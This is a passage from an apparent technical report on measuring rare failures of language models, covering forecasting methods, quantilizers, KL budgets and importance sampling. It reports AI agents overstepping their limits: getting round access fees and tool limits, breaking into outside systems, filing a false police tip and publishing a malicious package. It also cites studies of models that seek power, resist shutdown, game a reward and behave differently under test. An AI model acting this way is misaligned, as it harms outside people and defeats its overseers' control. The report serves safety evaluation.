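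The forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be tested. If the worst tested prompt had an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 1.7% to 18%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not eliminate it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how readily four models would give harmful information in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most cases, they scored each prompt by the probability that the model would respond with one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to calculate. Their baseline fits a bell curve to the scores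 of all the tested prompts, while their own method uses only the ten worst.

For worst-query risk, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 240 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Increasing the test size from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the average error from a factor of about 105 to about 22.

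The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate can make a model look safe to release. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. For behaviour frequency, their average error was a factor of about 6, while the baseline was off by a factor of thousands. The baseline's line follows typical prompts, and small errors in extrapolating from them become huge in the tail.

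Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that looked for any useful instructions in sampled answers rather than one specific sentence. The forecasts in this test were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In three cases out of four, they were correct about whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, such as to act as a cheerful medical assistant. For each one, the researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned option in questions with two possible answers about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its own weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

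Much of that advantage disappears in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. When no tested system prompt made the misaligned option more likely than not, the new method's error was 14 points and the other method's was 18. When the researchers combined answers over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The new method was still much better at forecasting how many system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned option. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the other method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it acts freely.

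The deployments in these experiments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, because the researchers had to measure the true risk to check each forecast. A billion prompts is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000. Extending the line in the worked example gives a forecast that the worst of a billion prompts would elicit the behaviour about 45% of the time, but nobody has checked a forecast for a deployment that much larger than its test.

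A forecast also assumes that the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst prompts in the test. The old catalogue number violates this assumption. It appears in one email in 10,000, so a test of 1,000 emails has a 90% chance of including none that mention it. The other emails' scores would not reflect it, so the line would fit well and the forecast would be far too low.

### Models that outsiders can only query

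The methods described so far need a model's weights, or at least the probabilities it assigns to its outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only the model's answers.

RARETRAP starts with 200 random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the space that a small "surrogate" language model uses to represent tokens, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. A small change in the numbers usually changes only a few tokens, so the algorithm can explore prompts gradually. It then applies splitting, setting the cutoff in each round to keep the 10% of prompts with the most severe answers.

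Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of waste, extremely long answers and endless repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated how often an answer reaches 20,000 tokens. They used successive cutoffs of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, with a 0.1 probability of reaching each cutoff after reaching the one before. In the last group of prompts, 33.5% produced answers that reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would have produced only about one such answer.

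GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts. Among ten open-weight models tested with one surrogate, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 100%. RARETRAP's estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling in four configurations, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

Like path sampling, the method needs a measure of severity that increases gradually, as length does.

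The choice of surrogate also changes the prompt distribution, and therefore the measured rate. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave 20,000-token answers to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to only 0.9% when a small Qwen model was the surrogate. Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of prompts. Neither set looks much like ordinary use; for example, Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that the rates are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions but should not be used to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

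### Do test prompts resemble real ones?

Every method in this section estimates a failure rate for the prompts the tester supplies. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The best evidence on how well this assumption holds comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used real conversations as the test.

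The researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to predict how often each would occur after release. The researchers later compared the predictions with the rates in real use. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

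Williams and colleagues worked out how much of each error came from changes in what users asked. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with those from the earlier model's conversations. Switching conversations changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved.

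This is encouraging for behaviours that occur a few times in every 100,000 conversations, as long as the product and its users change slowly. Predictions from WildChat, an older collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Because WildChat is public, outsiders can use it to test any company's models. The study left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, where prompts may change in other ways.

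Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or as tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, traditional tests would underestimate its failure rate, however many samples the tester draws.

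Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, which is again importance sampling.

Rare failure rates can also depend more on which prompts users send than common failure rates do. A common misbehaviour usually arises in many kinds of conversation, so changes in how often each kind occurs partly cancel out. A one-in-10-million failure may come from a single unusual request, which can become thousands of times more common if somebody publishes it as a jailbreak.

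The argument that bounds the harm from a quantilizer also bounds the failure rate in deployment. If no prompt is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most M times the rate in the test. This bound does not apply if users send prompts that the test could never have produced.

Wu and Hilton therefore suggest testing on a very broad distribution that gives every prompt the model might receive at least a small probability. This could in principle expose a model that behaves well only when it believes it is under test. But the broader the distribution, the larger M becomes. If some prompts are a million times as common in use as in the test, a tester would have to show that the failure rate in the test is below one in a billion to guarantee a rate below one in 1,000 in use. The definition of failure would also have to be strict enough that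 the model could not meet it by accident on a nonsensical prompt. Wu and Hilton's methods have reached one in a billion only for single tokens in models with up to four layers.

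## Rare failures over long tasks

An AI agent may take thousands of actions to finish one task, so even a tiny chance of failure per action can add up to a large chance of failure over the task. Repetition also weakens the guarantees of mild optimization, because a method that limits each decision may barely limit the whole sequence.

### How small rates add up

Suppose the appliance shop replaces its email model with an agent that manages stock, orders and deliveries. A typical task takes 10,000 steps, and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe failure. If the steps are independent, then

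chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Over a million steps, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To reduce the failure rate for a 10,000-step task to one in a million, the shop would need a rate of one in 10 billion per step. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 30 billion steps without a failure, or 3 million complete tasks.

Real steps are seldom independent. Correlation between steps can make a task's failure rate much lower than 1%, but not higher, because the rate can't exceed the number of steps times the average failure rate per step, and that product is 1% here. If failing steps come in runs of 100, say because the agent repeats the same mistake, only one in 10,000 tasks contains a failure, but each of those tasks goes much more badly wrong.

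Correlation between steps can also mislead a tester who measures steps separately. Suppose an agent working on a 10,000-step task fails one step in a million under ordinary conditions, but one step in 100,000 leaves it with a mistaken belief, such as that a recall has ended. From then on, it fails one step in 1,000. A tester who starts every trial from a clean state would measure one in a million and predict a failure rate of 1% per task. The actual rate would be about 9.5%, because the average failure rate per step over the whole task is much higher than the rate at the start.

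### Limiting whole plans or single steps

A quantilizer can select from the top fraction q of complete plans, or from the top fraction of the options at each step. Selecting a complete plan is a single decision, so the probability of failure is still at most 1/q times the base rate, however long the plan is.

For a step-by-step quantilizer, the ceiling depends on how many bad steps a failure needs. If one bad step is enough, each step, and therefore the whole task, becomes at most 1/q times as dangerous. This assumes the base rate per step holds in every situation the quantilizer reaches. If earlier choices can lead it into riskier situations, the failure depends on several steps.

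Suppose the agent can ship a recalled heater only by marking the recall as closed, overriding a block on shipping and then approving the order. The base policy has a one in 100 chance of taking the first step, and the same chance of taking each later step once it has taken the one before, so its chance of completing all three is one in a million. A step-by-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the chance of each step to one in 10, and the chance of the whole sequence to one in 1,000. In general, a failure that needs k coordinated steps can become up to (1/q)ᵏ times as common.

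| Failure | Base policy | Whole-plan quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Step-by-step quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 10,000 steps, each 1 in a million | 1% | up to 10% | up to 9.5% |
| Three particular steps, each 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | up to 1 in 100,000 | up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Six particular steps, each 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | up to 1 in 100,000 | up to 100% |

The step-by-step quantilizer reaches these ceilings only if the proxy reward ranks every bad step highly. The same is true of best-of-n sampling, with n in place of 1/q.

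Selecting among whole plans is safer than selecting at each step because it optimizes much less. Suppose a plan's proxy reward is the sum of 10,000 independent step scores that follow the same bell curve. Choosing from the top tenth of options at every step raises the total by about 17,500 times the standard deviation of one step's score, while choosing from the top tenth of whole plans raises it by only about 175 times. The step-by-step version could discard only the worst 0.023% of options at each step if it had to match the whole-plan quantilizer's guarantee for every possible failure.

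As a compromise, a designer could divide the task into ten blocks of 1,000 steps and quantilize each block. This would gain about 555 standard deviations. A failure could become more than ten times as common only if its steps fell in different blocks.

Whole-plan selection also depends on a simulation, because the agent can't carry out every plan and keep the best outcome. A shop can draft ten emails and send only one, but it can't take back heaters it has already shipped. The simulation may be wrong about exactly the unusual events that cause severe failures.

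### A small divergence per token

The KL divergence between an optimized policy and its base policy over a whole task is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over what the optimized policy writes. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, so reporting the per-token figure can make the model seem much closer to its base policy than it is over a long task.

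The next table applies the KL ceiling for a single output to a whole sequence. The base policy's chance of failing somewhere in the sequence is one in a million at every length.

| Tokens, at 0.01 nats each | Total KL divergence | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 500 | 5 nats | 41% |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 76% |
| 1,382 or more | 13.8 nats or more | 100% |

Once the total KL divergence passes ln(1/p), or 13.8 nats for p = 10⁻⁶, it no longer limits the probability of failure. A base policy that failed only once in a trillion would still reach its threshold after about 2,760 tokens, so making the base policy a million times safer only doubles the number of tokens this takes.

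A model that passes this point won't necessarily fail. Its 100 nats may come from harmless changes, such as a friendlier tone or shorter sentences, but we can't tell these from a dangerous change using the KL figure alone.

### Why an imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

All of these calculations start from the base policy's own failure rate. In work presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Cohen and colleagues argue that the base policy can fail much more often than the people it imitates, especially in new situations.

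Suppose the shop's agent learned from staff, and a customer asks about a kind of recall that no employee has dealt with. The agent considers it equally likely that staff always check the recall list or that they check it 80% of the time and otherwise just reassure the customer. A Bayesian imitator averages these two hypotheses and gives reassurance a probability of 10%, even if real staff would never do it. An optimizer that gets high ratings for reassurance can then make it certain with a KL divergence from the imitator of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

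Ordinary training does little to correct this. It minimizes the divergence of the imitator from the staff, averaged over what the staff do. In this situation, the misplaced 10% adds only −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats. The safety argument depends on the divergence of the optimized policy from the staff, which is infinite because the policy does something staff never do.

The formal result concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it observes. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that expresses them. The proof by Cohen and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

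1. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, and choose an event E that has never happened.
2. Write a second hypothesis that matches the first until E happens. After E, it predicts that the people will follow a plan with nearly the highest possible reward.
3. Both hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so no existing data can count against the second one. Its program is longer by some number of bits Δ, so it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
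4. Do this for every hypothesis. After E, the imitator must give at least about 2^−Δ of its total weight to the reward-seeking behaviour.

A policy that behaves this way after E therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ × ln 2 nats (0.69 nats per bit). Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and one number used in the search, plus a constant for the search program.

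The length of the task does not appear in this formula, so the policy incurs a penalty once, when it switches to the new behaviour, and can then continue indefinitely. The amount of training data matters only indirectly. As the imitator is trained on more data, the simplest events that are still new to it become more complex, which raises Δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

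The theorem doesn't show that every KL budget fails. If the extra program took 1,000 bits, the switch could use up to 693 nats, so the theorem wouldn't rule out preventing it with a lifetime budget of 100 nats. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would have a total allowance of 693 nats after 69,300 tokens. The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal.

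### The silent teacher

To look for this behaviour in a language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. The open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B was both the student and the base policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty stopped mattering, and a penalty large enough to prevent that also kept the agent from learning anything. They instead built a policy that could not exceed a fixed total budget per conversation, and ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent had learned much less than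 the others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the agent's silence left room for more replies. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy with moderate success.

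GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base policy against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should pay attention to total KL divergence, not KL divergence per token.

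They also argue that the agent moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks such as an apology for bothering them. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Web text contains blank templates and badly formatted transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned some of this silence from its training data.

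The experiment supports the claim that a KL budget can allow a permanent switch to simple, inhuman behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, reward-seeking behaviour is easy to reach because a short program can describe it, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. A silent teacher is also not a severe failure, and it was the usual outcome in the 20-nat runs.

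### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the averaging imitator with a pessimistic one. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If these probabilities add up to less than one, it asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

In the recall example, the lowest probability of reassuring the customer is zero and the lowest probability of checking the list is 80%. The imitator therefore checks the list 80% of the time and asks for help the other 20%. No policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can reassure the customer.

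If the true description of the staff is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the staff do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the staff. A designer can make the set as likely as desired to always contain the true description, but this requires a larger set and leads to more requests for help. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time, but under the theorem it may fall so slowly that the total number of requests never stops growing.

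The guarantee is strongest for things the trusted people never do. If staff make a disastrous mistake once in a million tasks, a budget of 20 nats still allows the optimized policy to make it every time. Cohen and colleagues also describe the method as computationally intractable, and nobody has tested it on a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

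One objection to the negative result is that no real model evaluates every computable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but they regard the imitator as an idealization of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so they expect the problem to become more relevant as prediction improves. A second objection is that modern training changes the probabilities of actions only gradually, which makes a model unlikely to do something very different from what has worked before. This may make bizarre failures less common, but a model can write natural sentences throughout a task and still make a decision with terrible consequences at the end.

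### Importance weights over long sequences

Long tasks also make the rate of rare failures harder to estimate. An importance weight is a product of one ratio per token, so the variance of its logarithm grows with output length.

Suppose that, among the proposal model's failures, each token adds an independent term with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logarithm of the importance weight. The weights then roughly follow a log-normal distribution, and the sample size needed for a given precision grows as the exponential of the logarithm's variance.

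| Tokens | Variance of the log weight | Samples needed, compared with even weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 3 times as many |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 22,000 times as many |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 3 × 10⁴³ times as many |

At 1,000 tokens, the median weight is about 1/150 of the average, so small samples will usually give estimates that are much too low.

Angell and colleagues wrote down an estimator for conversations with several turns but did not test it, citing limited computing power. A simulated user writes the user's side, and the weight is a product over turns:

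weight = Π (target model's probability of the reply ÷ proposal model's probability of the reply)

The user's messages do not affect the weight, because the same simulator writes them for either model. But the estimate describes simulated users, who may not behave like real ones. Angell and colleagues also give a version for models that reason before answering, in which the reasoning counts towards the weight even if the judge reads only the answer. A short answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has the same problem as a long answer.

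Switching between models, as Angell and colleagues do within single replies, could help here too. If the proposal generated only 100 of the 10,000 tokens, the weights would vary only as much as they do for 100 tokens. This would work for a failure that starts at a known point, such as when the shop's agent approves an order. Applying it to a failure whose steps are scattered through the task would be much harder.

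### Unintended actions on real websites

Since nobody has a tested estimator for long tasks, the available evidence consists largely of incidents that developers have found in their own records. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
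- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or a fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour to be much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

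As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the report does not state how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs was affected. Anthropic had also not finished the review. It began in July with cybersecurity tests and looked for the most severe cases before moving on to milder ones.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes the best-documented case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. On July 18, it told the Philadelphia police that it remembered seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic discovered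 this 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that.

The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, so its consequences were minor, but giving invented evidence to a murder investigation is a serious act. If testers define failures by their consequences, their results will depend on the police department's spam filter as well as the model. They therefore have to specify whether a failure is defined by the action or by its consequences.

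### Why an incident count is not a failure rate

The number of incidents on record depends on much more than how often a model fails:

incidents on record = tasks run × failure rate × share reviewed × share of failures the review catches

Suppose a company has found five failures. It might have run 10 million tasks with a failure rate of one in a million, reviewed them all and caught half of the failures. Or it might have run 100,000 tasks with a failure rate of one in 10,000, reviewed half of them and caught every failure in that half. The failure rate is 100 times as high in the second case. Without the number of tasks, the company can conclude only that the failure rate is above zero.

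Developers may review only a small share of transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that, before the summer's incidents, the company generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. More thorough reviews then found incidents that the earlier checks had missed.

The number of tasks is useful only if the tasks are comparable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organization. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a simulated network and finding hidden data. They were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

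That first search missed a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider follow-up search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

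A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute had a very different result. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately turned on internet access for this test.

| Record | Events | Reviewed | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
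| First Anthropic review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Wider Anthropic search | 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| UK AI Security Institute test | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| October report | not stated | not stated | unknown |

None of these figures is a general failure rate for Claude. The wider search included many transcripts from tasks that offered little opportunity for a break-in, and counted logs from subagents, so one task could produce several transcripts. The UK test used a single kind of challenge that encouraged the behaviour. The 141,006 runs in the first review differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date, as the news site btw.media notes. In both Anthropic reviews and the UK test, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect the released versions.

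The events were not independent either. Four of the six runs in the first review came from one scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. We don't know how many times Anthropic ran that scenario, so we can't tell whether the model attacked the real company nearly every time or only occasionally.

Another incident shows how strongly the steps within a task can depend on each other. Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. It needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. After several failed attempts to get a number, it found an email provider that didn't ask for one, opened the account and uploaded the package. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had written that this would be a real attack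 if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation and did not reconsider. Multiplying the base rates of the steps, as though they were independent, would have made the sequence look far less likely than it was.

Some published rates have a clear denominator, but it may be the wrong one for a long task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of safety results for an earlier model called Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a task takes 100 completions and each violation falls in a different task, up to 1% of tasks could contain a violation. The share is at most 0.01% if every completion in an affected task is a violation.

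## How the failure rate of a mild optimizer could be measured

A tester can estimate how often a quantilizer, a best-of-n sampler or an exact KL-regularized policy fails without running it. Each method only makes the base policy's outputs more or less likely, according to a formula based on their proxy reward. One large pool of base-policy outputs, each with a proxy score and a severe-failure label, is therefore enough to test all three. A trained model is harder to test because its density ratios to the base policy follow no such formula.

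### One pool of outputs for three methods

The worst-case ceilings assumed that the proxy ranks failures as high as possible. To find the actual failure rate, the tester gives each failure its own density ratio as a weight:

failure rate after optimization = average over base outputs of (density ratio × h)

Here h is 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws m outputs for a prompt and calculates the weights as follows.

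**Best-of-n.** Let F be an output's proxy-reward percentile, written as a fraction. The output wins if the other n − 1 drafts all score lower, which has probability Fⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n drafts can be the winner. Its density ratio is therefore n × Fⁿ⁻¹, and

estimate = (1/m) × Σ n × Fᵢⁿ⁻¹ × hᵢ

**Quantilizer.** Outputs in the top fraction q have a density ratio of 1/q, and all others have a ratio of zero. The tester counts the failures in the top fraction:

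estimate = failures in the top fraction q / (m × q)

**Exact KL-regularized policy.** The density ratio is exp(proxy reward / β) divided by its average, so

estimate = Σ exp(rᵢ/β) × hᵢ / Σ exp(rᵢ/β)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives equivalent formulas for best-of-n and the exact KL-regularized policy. The quantilizer formula, numerical examples and experimental designs below were worked out for this report and are not published findings.

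The same pool also covers a policy with a chi-squared penalty. *Best-of-Tails* explains that this policy's weights rise linearly with proxy reward instead of exponentially.

### The same failure rate in different places

Suppose the base policy fails once in 10,000 outputs and the developer uses best-of-100. If the failures are spread evenly over the proxy ranking, one output in 10,000 is a failure at every percentile, so picking the output with the highest proxy score leaves the failure rate at one in 10,000.

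If all the failures are instead spread evenly within the top 1%, one in 100 of those outputs is a failure. Best-of-100 selects an output from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, so its failure rate is 0.634 × 1%, or about 0.6%. Optimization makes failures 63 times as common as they are under the base policy, whose failure rate is the same in both cases.

The next table extends the example to all three methods at the same KL divergence, 3.6 nats. A quantilizer has this divergence when q = 1/37. If proxy reward follows a bell curve, the KL-regularized policy has it when β is 0.37 standard deviations.

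| Where the failures lie | Quantilizer | Best-of-100 | KL-regularized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all percentiles | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Evenly within the top 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Evenly within the top 1% | 0.37% | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| Evenly within the top 0.1% | 0.37% | 0.95% | 3.4% |
| The whole of the top 0.01% | 0.37% | 1.0% | 15% |

The methods barely differ until the failures are concentrated in the top 1% of rewards. In that range, the quantilizer's density ratio is at most 37 and best-of-100's is at most 100, while the KL-regularized policy's keeps growing with the reward. Wahi (2026) makes the general point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that ranking methods by distance from the base policy does not rank them by vulnerability to a flawed score.

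### What the estimates assume

The best-of-n formula assumes that no two outputs have the same proxy reward. Ties are common when scores have a maximum, as the appliance shop's star ratings do. If 10% of replies get five stars and the sampler breaks ties at random, best-of-100 makes each of those replies 10 times as common. A tester who used F = 1 in the formula would get 100 and overestimate the danger tenfold. With ties, the correct density ratio is (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻), where F⁻ is the share of outputs that score strictly lower and the numerator is the exact probability from Beirami and colleagues.

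Percentiles also have to be calculated among outputs to the same prompt, because best-of-n compares drafts of the same reply. A dangerous answer to an angry email may score low compared with answers to other emails and still be the highest-rated answer to that one. The tester should calculate a failure rate for each prompt and then average over prompts.

Errors in F matter most near the top of the ranking, where Fⁿ⁻¹ changes quickly. We can avoid estimating F by imagining that the tester draws n outputs at random from the pool of m. The output ranked k-th from the bottom wins if the other n − 1 come from the k − 1 below it, so its chance of winning is

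(ways to choose n − 1 outputs from k − 1) / (ways to choose n outputs from m)

Adding these chances over all the failures gives an estimate that is correct on average for any pool with at least n outputs.

The pool must also contain enough failures. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a million outputs contain about 100. If all of these are spread evenly over the top 1% of the ranking, the estimate for best-of-100 has a standard error of about 10% of its value. If they are spread evenly over the whole ranking, the standard error is about 70%, because only the few failures near the top have large weights. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds which imply that the average squared weight for best-of-n is at most n²/(2n − 1). This is about 50 when n is 100, so 100 evenly spread failures are only about as informative as two with equal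 weights.

The failure rate of the KL-regularized policy in the table is harder to estimate. With the same pool, the standard error would be about 58% if the failures were in the top 1%, and about 370% if they were evenly spread. The estimate depends mostly on a few outputs with extreme rewards, and a million samples contain hardly any of them.

Reweighting saves only a modest amount of sampling for a single value of n. A tester could instead divide the million outputs into 10,000 groups of 100 and count the failures among the winners. The standard errors would be about 13% and 100%, instead of 10% and 70% with reweighting. The main advantage of reweighting is that one labelled pool serves every value of n, q and β. It also lets the tester label only the top 10% of outputs, because only about one best-of-100 winner in 38,000 comes from the other 90%.

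### Why a trained model requires a different method

KL-regularized training may not reach the exact solution. Two replies with the same proxy reward may then have very different density ratios, and weighting them by exp(proxy reward / β) would describe a different policy from the one in use.

A tester who has both models can check for this. In the exact solution, the logarithm of the density ratio equals proxy reward / β minus a constant for each prompt. The tester can calculate both models' probabilities for a set of outputs and see whether, within each prompt, the log ratio differs from proxy reward / β by the same amount for every output. If the amount varies, the tester has to use the trained model's own probabilities in the weights.

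The outputs could in principle still come from the base policy, but the base policy may almost never write what the trained model writes. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling requires roughly exp(KL divergence) samples if the logarithms of the weights stay fairly close to their average. That is about 400 samples at 6 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats.

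These figures are for ordinary averages. For a rare failure, Chatterjee and Diaconis measure the divergence of the trained model's failures from everything the sampling model writes. An identity in Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, lets us split the result into two factors:

samples required ≈ (1 / sampling model's failure rate) × exp(D)

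D is the KL divergence of the trained model's failures from the sampling model's failures. The table compares a base policy that fails once in 10,000 outputs with a proposal model that fails half the time.

| D | Samples from the base policy | Samples from the proposal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 10,000 | 2 |
| 5 nats | 1.5 million | 300 |
| 10 nats | 220 million | 44,000 |
| 20 nats | 4.9 trillion | 970 million |

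A precise estimate takes many times these numbers of samples. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that the number needed can also grow with the chi-squared divergence, which is much larger than exp(KL) when a few weights are huge. In the earlier example with bell-curve rewards, exp(KL) is 37 and the chi-squared divergence is about 1,400.

Angell and colleagues use steering, and Yang and colleagues use retraining, to try to reduce these two factors. The same approach should work for a mildly optimized model if the tester starts from that model instead of the base policy.

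Tests of whether the sample was large enough can be misleading. The weights of all outputs, safe and unsafe, should average one, so an average of 0.2 shows that the sample has missed most of what the trained model writes. But the average could be 0.999 even if the sample has missed failures that make up one in 1,000 of the model's outputs. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging accuracy from the variance of the observed weights. Beh and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true rate if and only if the weight of a typical failure by the model under test is negligible compared with the number of samples times the true failure rate. The tester can roughly check this condition for failures in the sample, by using the estimate in place of the true rate, but not for failures the sample missed.

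### What researchers have measured so far

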